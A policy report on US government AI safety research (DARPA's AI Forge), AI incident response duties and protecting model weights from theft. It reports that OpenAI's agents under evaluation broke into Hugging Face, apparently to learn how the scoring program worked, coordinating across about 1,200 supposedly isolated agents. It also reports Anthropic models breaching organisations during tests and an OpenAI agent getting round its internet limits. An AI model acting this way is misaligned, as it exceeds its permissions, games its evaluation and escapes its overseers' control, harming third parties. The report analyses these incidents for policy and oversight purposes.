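Tests for loss of control are unreliable partly because researchers poorly understand why models behave as they do. Three of the presidential documents call for agencies to support research on this. Biden's NSM-25 gave the task to eight agencies and put none of them in charge. The Trump White House's Action Plan chose the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky early research for the Pentagon, to lead the work. DARPA launched its programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. Four days later, Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11, which gives agencies a general research duty and again puts none of them in charge.

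### What the research is for

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. Suppose an intelligence analyst receives a model output that identifies a ship as probably smuggling weapons. The analyst can ask for reasons, but the reply is also generated text and may not describe what led to the first answer. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's research agenda, many current methods show only that some feature mattered to a decision. An operator needs to know what caused the decision and how the model would behave under stress.

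Control research aims to build systems that "reliably execute human intent". A system with no ordinary software bugs can still fail at this if its developers rewarded the wrong thing in training or if what it learned doesn't carry over to a new situation.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone attacks it. For example, an enemy might plant misleading files in the data a developer collects from the internet. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that such huge data sets are clean, so it wants models that can tolerate some bad data.

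The usual argument for public funding is that companies won't do enough of this research themselves. In the talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026), the manager of AI Forge, said, "The market will not solve this organically." Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* gives two reasons. Competition pushes companies to prioritize more capable models over more reliable ones, and the research is so hard that even willing companies make slow progress.

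Developers have commercial reasons to work on all three aims, since few businesses would buy an agent that ignores its instructions or follows those of unauthorized users. The argument for public funding is therefore strongest where few customers would pay for the work, such as making models withstand attack by a foreign military. It is also strong for basic findings that would help a company's rivals as much as the company that paid for them.

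### Eight agencies, one agency, all agencies

The table compares the research duties in the three documents.

| | NSM-25 | Action Plan | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | DOD, Commerce, DOE, DHS, ODNI, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | DARPA with CAISI and NSF | "Agencies" |
| Leader | None | DARPA | None |
| Subjects | Safety and trustworthiness; security, robustness and reliability | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness | Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability |
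| Other work | Unclassified guidance on weaknesses in AI systems | A place in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan; a hackathon for academics | Best practices to keep the national security agencies in the lead |
| Deadline | None | None | None |
| Money | None | None | None |

The 2024 national security memorandum states that safety research "may include" interpretability. Its other examples are formal methods (mathematical proofs that software meets its specification), privacy technology, ways to protect civil liberties, how people interact with AI, and the effects of labelling fake and authentic content. Because these topics were optional, an agency could have complied by studying only fake content, without any work on interpretability. Biden did not list control as a separate topic, although he asked for research on the security and reliability of "AI systems and controls".

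The Action Plan is narrower and clearer than the 2024 memorandum. It leaves out the work on civil liberties and fake content, makes interpretability an aim in its own right, and assigns one agency to start a programme.

In NSPM-11, the White House dropped the word "interpretability" but asked for steerability, and engineers may find it hard to shape a model's internal behaviour without understanding what happens inside it. The memorandum's definition of robustness is broader than DARPA's aim because it covers performance outside the conditions a system was built for. Research on drones that can see through dust would therefore qualify, even if it didn't involve attacks on them.

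It is also unclear which agencies have the duty. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, interprets it as applying to all federal agencies. The wording supports this, because the memorandum uses "agencies" for executive departments and agencies in general. However, Trump didn't address the memorandum to the NSF or the Commerce Department, two of DARPA's research partners. He also tied the research to "mission requirements" and to the leadership of the national security agencies, which suggests that he mainly meant those agencies.

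### From public trust to military use

Biden's 2024 memorandum required research to improve "foundational understanding" of AI safety, security and trustworthiness. The requirement is in the section on managing risks to all three, which covers deliberate misuse and accidents. The 2025 Action Plan supports the research because unpredictable models are hard to use where "lives are at stake". According to the plan's text in AGORA, the research could allow the United States to use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

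This difference is easy to exaggerate, because NSM-25 was also a national security document and Biden wanted the armed forces to use more AI. A method for finding out why a model made a mistake is equally useful to the armed forces and to hospitals. The change of purpose matters more for research with little military value, such as work on discrimination or on how ordinary users come to trust a chatbot. The 2024 list included that work, but the later documents do not.

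### How AI Forge works

DARPA based its research agenda on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from military and intelligence agencies. The agenda has 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness. One is to trace the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps. Another is to check scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise.

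Universities lead the projects. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice asking universities about their capabilities, describes projects that last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with "several" awards a year. Universities had three weeks to reply, and DARPA's *AI Forge* web page reports nearly 130 responses.

*About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, sets out the procedure. Each university can submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. A council chooses which teams present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside Research, the programme's manager, negotiates the contracts. Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. DARPA leads the council and the NSF is co-lead, according to Marge.

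The companies supply computing power and credits for using their models. In return they get early software, contact with promising researchers and help with security clearances for their facilities. This solves a problem for universities, which rarely have the computers or the access to study the most advanced models. But it also gives companies influence over research on their own products. Researchers who hope for more credits have some reason not to embarrass the company that supplies them. The companies also helped choose the challenges, and universities that answered DARPA's notice had to accept that company representatives might review their submissions.

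DARPA partly offsets this by asking teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which would let anyone use a new method, including civilian developers and critics of the companies. It is less certain whether outsiders will also see the unflattering results that a method produces.

The eligibility rules exclude some of the people best placed to help. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part. Such restrictions are common in defence work, but they fit poorly with Biden's view in NSM-25 that the American AI industry owes much of its success to immigrants. The national laboratories can't join, although their staff test models for nuclear risk. DOE and DHS, which had research duties under NSM-25, are not on the published list of government sponsors.

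### Money and results so far

The Action Plan gave no budget for the programme. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a Defense Department press release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, has the best public figure, listing AI Forge at $40 million in an agreement with the NSF. The release doesn't give the number of years covered or each agency's share.

In the first round, DARPA capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing. At that size, the full $40 million would pay for 26 projects, while 129 institutions have joined the programme. The $40 million is four times CAISI's yearly budget but small for the Pentagon, which promised $200 million for automated cloud laboratories in the same release. DARPA had spent more than $2 billion on AI since 2018 through its AI Next campaign, according to the agency's *Reimagining the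 future of artificial intelligence for national security*.

The first round had closed by 27 August 2026, but the programme's website then listed no active projects or published outcomes, and DARPA doesn't appear to have announced any awards since. DARPA launched the programme only in June, so this is not yet a sign of failure. However, the published documents set no overall target, such as a level of accuracy that explanations must reach, so even in a few years it may be hard to say whether the programme has succeeded.

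DARPA has revised the research agenda for the second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, down from 15, and a new fourth aim, "AI Assurance", which concerns how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. One of the new control challenges concerns AI systems that carry out research and development on their own, so the programme will support research on a danger for which no agency has a public duty to test models. In late November the website still gave 23 October as the publication date for the next schedule, so either the second round was late or the page was out of date.

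The Action Plan's recommendation had no legal force, but it led to an identifiable programme, and DARPA's agenda cites the relevant page of the plan as its mandate. The research duty in NSM-25 was binding, but it is much harder to connect to any programme. Agencies that already funded such work could have complied by continuing it. Naming a leader and a specific product seems to have mattered more here than making the duty binding.

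### The strategic plan, the NSF and the hackathon

The White House also wanted to prioritize the three aims in a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending across agencies. Work on that plan began before the Action Plan came out. Officials invited comments from 29 April to 29 May 2025 on how to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 version, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* from NITRD, the government's coordinating office for computing research. The new plan was to cover three to five years. The White House does not appear to have published it, so it is unclear how much weight interpretability would get against other AI research.

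In September 2025 the directors of OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy sent agencies research priorities for fiscal year 2027, with AI and quantum computing at the top, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). But an agency could follow a general preference for AI by funding more capable models instead of more predictable ones.

The NSF's other awards are similarly hard to connect to the three aims. In *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, issued after the Action Plan appeared, Stone, who was then running the foundation, promised new institutes for basic AI research and for applications in fields such as health and education. The foundation also leads the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models. Biden and Trump both supported it in their documents. The Wilson Center's *America's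 AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the resource has helped more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. These figures cover AI research of every kind and don't show how many teams studied interpretability, control or robustness.

The Action Plan's remaining proposal was a hackathon, a short event at which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws. It offered a cheap way to find faults in existing systems while longer research continued. The White House wanted DOD, DOE, CAISI, DHS, the NSF and academic partners to coordinate it, but did not say who should start or when. Neither DARPA's agenda nor the Wilson Center's review mentions the event, and it is unclear whether the agencies held it.

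Another DARPA programme, CLARA, does include competitive hackathons. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes them as events for the programme's participants, so they don't match the open academic event in the plan.

### Praise and doubts about funding

Outside researchers have generally welcomed the choice of subjects. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan's attention to interpretability "a promising step". *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the programme's work as "a crucial step" towards government and military use of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

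The federation warned that the plan would remain "aspirational" without money, staff and clear timelines, and that deep cuts across the government contradicted the plan's ambitions. DARPA has since addressed part of this criticism for interpretability by setting up a programme with a manager and regular funding rounds, but it is still unclear whether the programme is large enough.

The federation also wanted the government to favour interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes work. The Action Plan's research recommendations don't include this. This preference might achieve more than a modest grant programme, because developers competing for large contracts would have to pay for some of the research themselves. But current methods explain only parts of a model's behaviour, so a strict rule could leave agencies with nothing to buy.

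Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to build on AI Forge with larger and steadier funding, starting by passing the Reliable AI Research Act. It cites the National Institutes of Health, whose research grants led to more biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a drug company can patent and sell what it learns from public research, while a company that makes its model easier to understand may have nothing extra to sell.

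## When an AI system causes an incident: response duties and the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models and data. Federal agencies already had some duties for AI incidents, most of them from the 2025 Action Plan, in which the White House extended the government's procedures for cyber attacks to AI systems. Those procedures assume that the intruder is an outsider, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and the company took a week to realise they were responsible.

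### The duties on paper

The earliest duty was to warn developers. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), or NSM-25, made AISI the government's main channel for telling a developer that someone could use its model to do significant harm to public safety. It did not create a channel for developers to alert the government or make anyone responsible for responding once a model had caused harm. The duty to warn developers ended when NSM-25 did, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, though CAISI could still contact OpenAI under their testing agreement.

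| Document | Task | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 (until June 2026) | Tell the developer about a dangerous model | AISI | An agency finds that someone could use a model to harm public safety significantly |
| Action Plan | Add AI to the playbooks for cyber incidents | CISA | A federal agency suffers an attack or finds a flaw in its systems |
| Action Plan | Help prepare response teams, with standards and portable equipment | NIST, including CAISI | Before an incident |
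| Action Plan | Set up a centre for sharing AI threat information | DHS, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office | At all times |
| Action Plan | Advise companies on AI-specific flaws and threats | DHS | At all times |
| NSPM-11 | None; the memorandum only defines AI incident response | Nobody in the public text | An AI system performs worse, or loses or leaks data |

CISA's playbooks give civilian agencies steps to follow in an attack, from detection to recovery. In the plan's text, held by AGORA, the White House recommends that the playbooks require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI. A security officer who knows how to isolate a hacked server may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's strange answers come from an ordinary bug or from poisoned data. The change would help an agency whose own AI system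 had gone wrong or whose network an AI agent had entered. It would place no duty on AI companies, because the playbooks are for the government's own systems.

NIST and CAISI have done some of the preparatory work through the May workshop on AI incidents and the October advice on control incidents. The advice came three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

In NSPM-11, the White House defined AI incident response as everything from preparation to recovery in cases of "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems". The definition covers both malfunctions and attacks. It fits a case where an army unit's image-recognition software starts to miss vehicles, but not the Hugging Face case as well, because OpenAI's agents had not become less capable. A lawyer might argue that an agent malfunctions when it exceeds its task, but the definition concerns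 damage to the AI system, and the main victim in July was another company.

The definition also has no effect in the public text, because none of the memorandum's instructions use the term. The drafters may have removed a section that used it, or the classified annex may contain the duty.

### The threat-sharing centre

The plan's AI centre would be an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. Banking, electricity and other industries have long had such centres, through which members warn one another about attacks. The AI centre would be the first not tied to a particular sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This makes sense because a hospital and a bank may use the same model and share its weaknesses, but it also makes it less obvious which companies should join the centre and pay for it.

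Progress on the centre was slow. Some time before July 2026, Nick Andersen, one of CISA's leaders, told reporters that a draft memo on how to set it up was "working its way through" the agencies, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Officials were still considering several options. Andersen wanted a design that companies would accept, so that they would not create "a separate, parallel group".

Two related channels opened that July. CISA set up a framework of councils through which the government and infrastructure operators can exchange information about threats (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). On 14 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. Developers of open-source AI models also take part in Gold Eagle, according to Reuters' *US to launch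 AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

Gold Eagle could help a company repair a flaw that an agent had exploited, but it is not meant to determine whose agent it was. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies considering such schemes to think about their liability and the confidentiality of what they share. Those concerns would be much greater for a developer reporting a break-in by its own system than for one reporting a bug in someone else's software.

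CISA also has fewer people to do this work. More than a thousand have left, including experts in AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive, although Andersen insisted that the agency was ready for its part in the June 2026 order. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, says CISA has lost a third of its staff and notes that the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. In May, unnamed sources told Axios that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos and similar models (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). One said that CISA employees no longer seemed free to work with industry as they once had.

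### The break-ins of 2026

The table lists the main incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face made public.

| Date in 2026 | Incident | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models breached three organisations during evaluations | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on 16 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July |
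| Summer | OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | OpenAI, by 25 September |
| Not given | A fourth hacking incident involving Anthropic's models | Anthropic, in early September |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training got round limits on its internet access | OpenAI, by 25 September |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that announced an attack before the developer did. In the other cases, the public relied on the developer to notice and admit what its system had done. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, at least three months before the company disclosed it. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company had set up the evaluations incorrectly, and malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

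OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, more than five weeks after tracing the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, published their own reports the same day. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

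The published investigations therefore came from OpenAI, the company responsible, and two nonprofits without the power to demand evidence. Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from these three organisations. That doesn't rule out a federal investigation, because the FBI often works on intrusions for months without announcing it.

The existing duties apply most directly to the probing of government websites. CISA's playbooks already cover how civilian agencies should respond to suspicious activity. But probing a website is less serious than breaking into it, and automated programs probe public websites all the time. An agency could easily record the visit without learning that an AI agent had made it, so even a good playbook might not have helped until OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

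OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connects the pause to the probing, while the Press Trust of India attributes it to the incident of 20 September. None of the incident duties in the presidential documents would have let an agency order such a pause.

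### Two inquiries and an accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can demand documents from AI developers and sue them for deceiving the public, powers that CAISI and CISA lack. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, although the inquiry may have expanded to cover the incident.

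The inquiry is still a change of direction, because the White House had recommended in the Action Plan that the FTC's Biden-era investigations be reviewed to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". But an FTC case usually takes months or years, so it can penalise a company after an incident but does little to contain one.

In early September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate inquiry into the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Congress can publish what it learns and change the law, but it doesn't direct the agencies' response to an attack. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will also look into AI companies' conduct over the past two years.

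On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and external auditors that Trump called "morally binding". It also calls for a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

These measures rightly focus on what happens inside the developer, since OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of agents during their own evaluations, before any agency could have intervened. An auditor with access to the records could also establish what happened without relying on the company's summary. But Hugging Face needed to know within days whose agents had attacked it, and internal oversight helps an outside victim only if the developer tells the victim what it learns.

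### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes his social media post, which presented the Force as a follow-up to the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes him as a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and had earlier helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice.

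The other members Trump named are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The administration isn't presenting it as a regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

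The Force's legal basis is uncertain, but it may be Executive Order 14434, in which Trump imposed the term "Super Intelligence" on the same day as the accord. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* links that order to the formation of a new task force at the Justice Department. A president can make his officials meet and write a report without a new law, but a group he sets up this way can't regulate companies on its own authority. It has to rely on the powers its members' agencies already hold.

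The Force's task on incidents matches those limits. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the Force must examine how organisations now report AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. The Force has 120 days to send Trump its wider report, which is due on 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement rather than the first meeting.

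Clayton links the Force to the NSA, which is part of the intelligence community he coordinates. The Force's link to CAISI is weaker on paper, because neither list of members includes anyone from the Commerce Department. The White House's growing control over CAISI may provide another link, but Kratsios and Cairncross, who are managing that change, are not on the lists either. Ferguson's membership could be useful because his agency can compel companies to answer questions. It also puts the head of an agency investigating AI companies on a body that coordinates the government's dealings with them.

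CISA's absence is harder to understand, because the Force is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure operators, who already work with CISA. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out the omission the day after the announcement. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the Force could struggle in its work with those operators without the agency. CISA may be contributing in private. If it isn't, the officials reviewing how the government learns about AI incidents are working without the agency that keeps the incident playbooks.

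The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force includes the FBI and will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an investigation involving AI and before they bring charges, which would help the department notice a series of similar incidents.

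The memorandum is mostly about people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraudsters. An AI agent that breaks into a company during a test fits none of those descriptions, and the main hacking law is hard to apply when nobody intended the intrusion. The most relevant part may be the plan to write guidance on companies' compliance measures. A prosecutor could then ask whether a developer had taken reasonable precautions, which is easier to establish than intent. Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

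### A cyber procedure for a developer's own agents

In the Action Plan, the White House justified its work on incidents by the need to be ready "if systems fail", and placed that work next to its recommendations on protecting AI from hackers. In both cases the AI system breaks down or comes under attack, whereas in the 2026 break-ins it was the attacker.

Much of the cyber model still applies to the victim. Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, remove the agents, repair its systems and warn its users, as it would have done after an attack by people. Better information sharing might also have shortened the incident. OpenAI traced the attack four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If Hugging Face had been able to send technical details of the intrusion to every large developer on the first day, OpenAI might have recognised its agents sooner. This is a good argument for the AI centre,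 provided developers join it as possible sources of an attack as well as possible targets.

The model works less well for finding and stopping the attacker. In an ordinary case, investigators have to identify people who are hiding, often abroad, while the victim tries to keep them out. When the intruder is a developer's agent, the company can switch it off and has records of its instructions and actions. This helps greatly if the company cooperates, but otherwise the government has to rely for evidence on the organisation with the most to lose. CNAS (2025), a report by a Washington think tank, lists incident response among the main capacities the government needs to manage AI risk, and warns that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies.

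Fixing the victim's systems may also achieve little. If Hugging Face closes the gap that the agents used, the same model may find another one elsewhere the next time its developer gives it a similar task. A lasting fix requires changing the model or how its developer tests it. CISA has little experience with either, which is a reason to involve CAISI in the response from the start, as the White House proposed for federal agencies in the playbook recommendation.

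Some people want to strengthen the cyber model by giving AI a formal place in it. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls on the government to treat the AI industry as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency. Developers would get access to more federal services and tools, and CISA would have a standing relationship with them that could save time in an emergency. But the proposal aims to protect models and data centres from attack, and would not by itself require a developer to tell CISA that one of its agents had attacked someone else.

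Developers have some reason to tell the government about incidents even without a legal duty. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed damaging incidents in 2026, and a company that conceals one risks much greater damage if the victim finds out. But some of those disclosures came late enough that other laboratories could have run similar evaluations without knowing of the danger. Rules for reporting ordinary cyber incidents might not help, because they generally apply to the organisation that suffers an attack.

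Such rules can also overlook near misses. The OpenAI agent that got round its internet limits on 20 September consulted an outside chatbot, and no victim of that incident has come forward. There may have been little to report as a cyber incident, but it was serious enough for OpenAI to stop the training run. The October advice from CAISI, CISA and the NSA covers such cases in its definition of a "control incident", which doesn't require a break-in or a victim. The Force could recommend that developers report control incidents to a named agency within a fixed number of days. Under existing authorities, this would probably have to be a request unless Congress made it law.

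## Protecting models from theft: intelligence agencies and industry

A developer can't switch off a stolen copy of its model after an incident. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and run it where nobody is watching. Testing and staged access both assume that the developer controls who uses a model, so a theft can make them ineffective. Unlike most duties on frontier AI risk, the duty to protect models from theft grew under both presidents. Biden mainly asked intelligence agencies to study the threat, while in June 2026 Trump told four agencies to help companies defend themselves.

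### What a thief can take

The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Someone who copies the weights needs only enough computers to run the model. A rival could also steal training methods, such as ways to prepare data or reduce the cost of training, and use them to build its own model.

Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, NSM-25, calls such secrets "critical technical artifacts" and defines them as information that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" for anyone other than the developer. Model weights meet this definition, and training data and code sometimes do. Because the definition depends on what the information lets someone do, it can cover new kinds of secrets as the technology changes.

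Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without a break-in. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. The student can't acquire all of the teacher's abilities this way, and its developer still needs advanced computers, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run.

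A large enough collection of a model's answers arguably fits Biden's definition, because it makes the model's abilities cheaper to recreate. However, he didn't mention distillation in the memorandum's section on foreign intelligence threats, which lists older methods, including research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage.

### From studying the threat to helping companies

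| | NSM-25 | Action Plan | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence work | Review intelligence priorities; list weak points in the AI supply chain | Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States |
| Who helps developers | No agency named | DOD, DHS, CAISI and intelligence agencies | DOD, DOE, ODNI and the NSA |
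| Kind of help | "Appropriate Government assistance", as necessary | Collaboration on security | Six examples, from shared intelligence to staff vetting |
| Deadline for that help | None | None | 3 October 2026 |

Biden gave the National Security Council staff and ODNI until 22 January 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration, to review the government's intelligence priorities. They had to recommend changes that would help the government detect foreign threats to American AI and related industries, such as chipmaking. By 22 April, ODNI had to work with five departments to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to keep reducing those risks. Biden didn't require any of them to publish the results.

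A foreign investor might also get secrets by buying a stake in an AI company, if the deal comes with access to its research. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies, reviews such deals for security risks. Biden told it to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques, hardware advances, critical technical artifacts or similar secrets. NSPM-11 has no equivalent instruction, but the committee gets its powers from statute and can still consider such access.

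The 2025 AI Action Plan recommends that agencies work with leading developers so that companies can "actively protect" their work from hackers, insiders and other threats. It goes further than Biden's general offer of assistance by naming the agencies, but it doesn't specify what they should provide.

NSPM-11 does. Under section 4(c), DOD, DOE, ODNI and the NSA's AI Security Center must develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks". The White House suggests that the agencies could:

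- share intelligence about threats;
- run joint exercises in which experts attack AI systems to find weaknesses;
- help companies vet their staff;
- support security research that companies can't do alone;
- strengthen the physical and cyber security of data centres;
- give the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive.

Some of this would be hard for a company to buy. A developer can hire guards and security engineers, but it can't intercept a foreign spy service's messages to learn which of its employees the service is trying to recruit. Staff vetting matters because an employee with legitimate access to the weights doesn't have to get past the company's outer defences.

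The memorandum doesn't name the Commerce Department or DHS as partners, although both had a role in the Action Plan's version of this duty. Leaving out Commerce is awkward because its CAISI already has agreements with five leading developers. A company might therefore deal with CAISI about testing and with the NSA about theft. Trump told the partner agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable".

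The agencies had 120 days to develop the partnerships. NSPM-11 doesn't require them to announce any, and it is unclear how many they had formed by 3 October.

### High-security data centres

More secure data centres would mainly protect model weights, since the weights have to be on a computer whenever someone uses the model. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that data centres have also become more attractive targets during periods of geopolitical tension.

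The Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, which would have to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". DOD, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, were to lead the work with help from industry. The plan also recommended keeping foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of the infrastructure that supports AI.

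The proposed standards are for data centres that the military and intelligence agencies use. They could protect the copy of a model that runs on classified data, but a spy could still try to steal the copy on the developer's commercial servers. A company could adopt the standards voluntarily, but it might hesitate if they made its computers more expensive or slowed down its researchers.

NSPM-11 came out more than ten months after the plan and refers to "appropriate high security requirements" without citing a standard. This suggests that the agencies hadn't finished one, or had classified it. The memorandum called for a roadmap by 3 September 2026 that should include new high-security computing facilities, if Congress provided the money. It also called for baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies by 3 October. It is unclear whether any of this work has produced a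 data-centre standard.

### The advisory on Chinese developers

The government's public response to theft in 2026 has dealt mostly with distillation. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Defense One (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Each account may look ordinary on its own, so a company has to detect that thousands of them are acting together.

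On 23 April, the Office of Science and Technology Policy sent agencies a memorandum on the subject, NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists its four commitments: to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum also warned that distillation could remove a model's security protections. A student model might gain the teacher's hacking skills without learning to refuse requests from criminals.

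The most detailed product so far is the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused, and concludes that the Chinese government was likely aware of their activities. The companies allegedly reached American models through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

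The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also recommend that model developers and cloud companies compare what they see, since a campaign spread across several providers may look small to each of them.

The advisory's most unusual suggestion is to "subtly alter" the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the data is less useful for training. This could work well against a company that trains on whatever it collects, but the advisory also reports that Chinese developers check answer quality to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer whom a provider wrongly suspects would also get worse answers without knowing it.

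The advisory partly fulfils NSTM-4's promise to share information, and it appeared less than a month before the deadline for the NSPM-11 partnerships. CISA and the FBI helped to write it, although section 4(c) names neither them nor their parent departments. It doesn't help companies protect their weights from theft, which would give a thief the complete model. Google's threat researchers warned the same day that hackers were targeting weights, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The partnerships may be dealing with that threat in private, since publishing a company's defences would help attackers get past them.

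### How strong the case against distillation is

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work, "not a supplement" to it. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer, reports that some American researchers disagree, including Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive. They think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent progress. Ball's view deserves some weight because his employer is one of the companies complaining about distillation.

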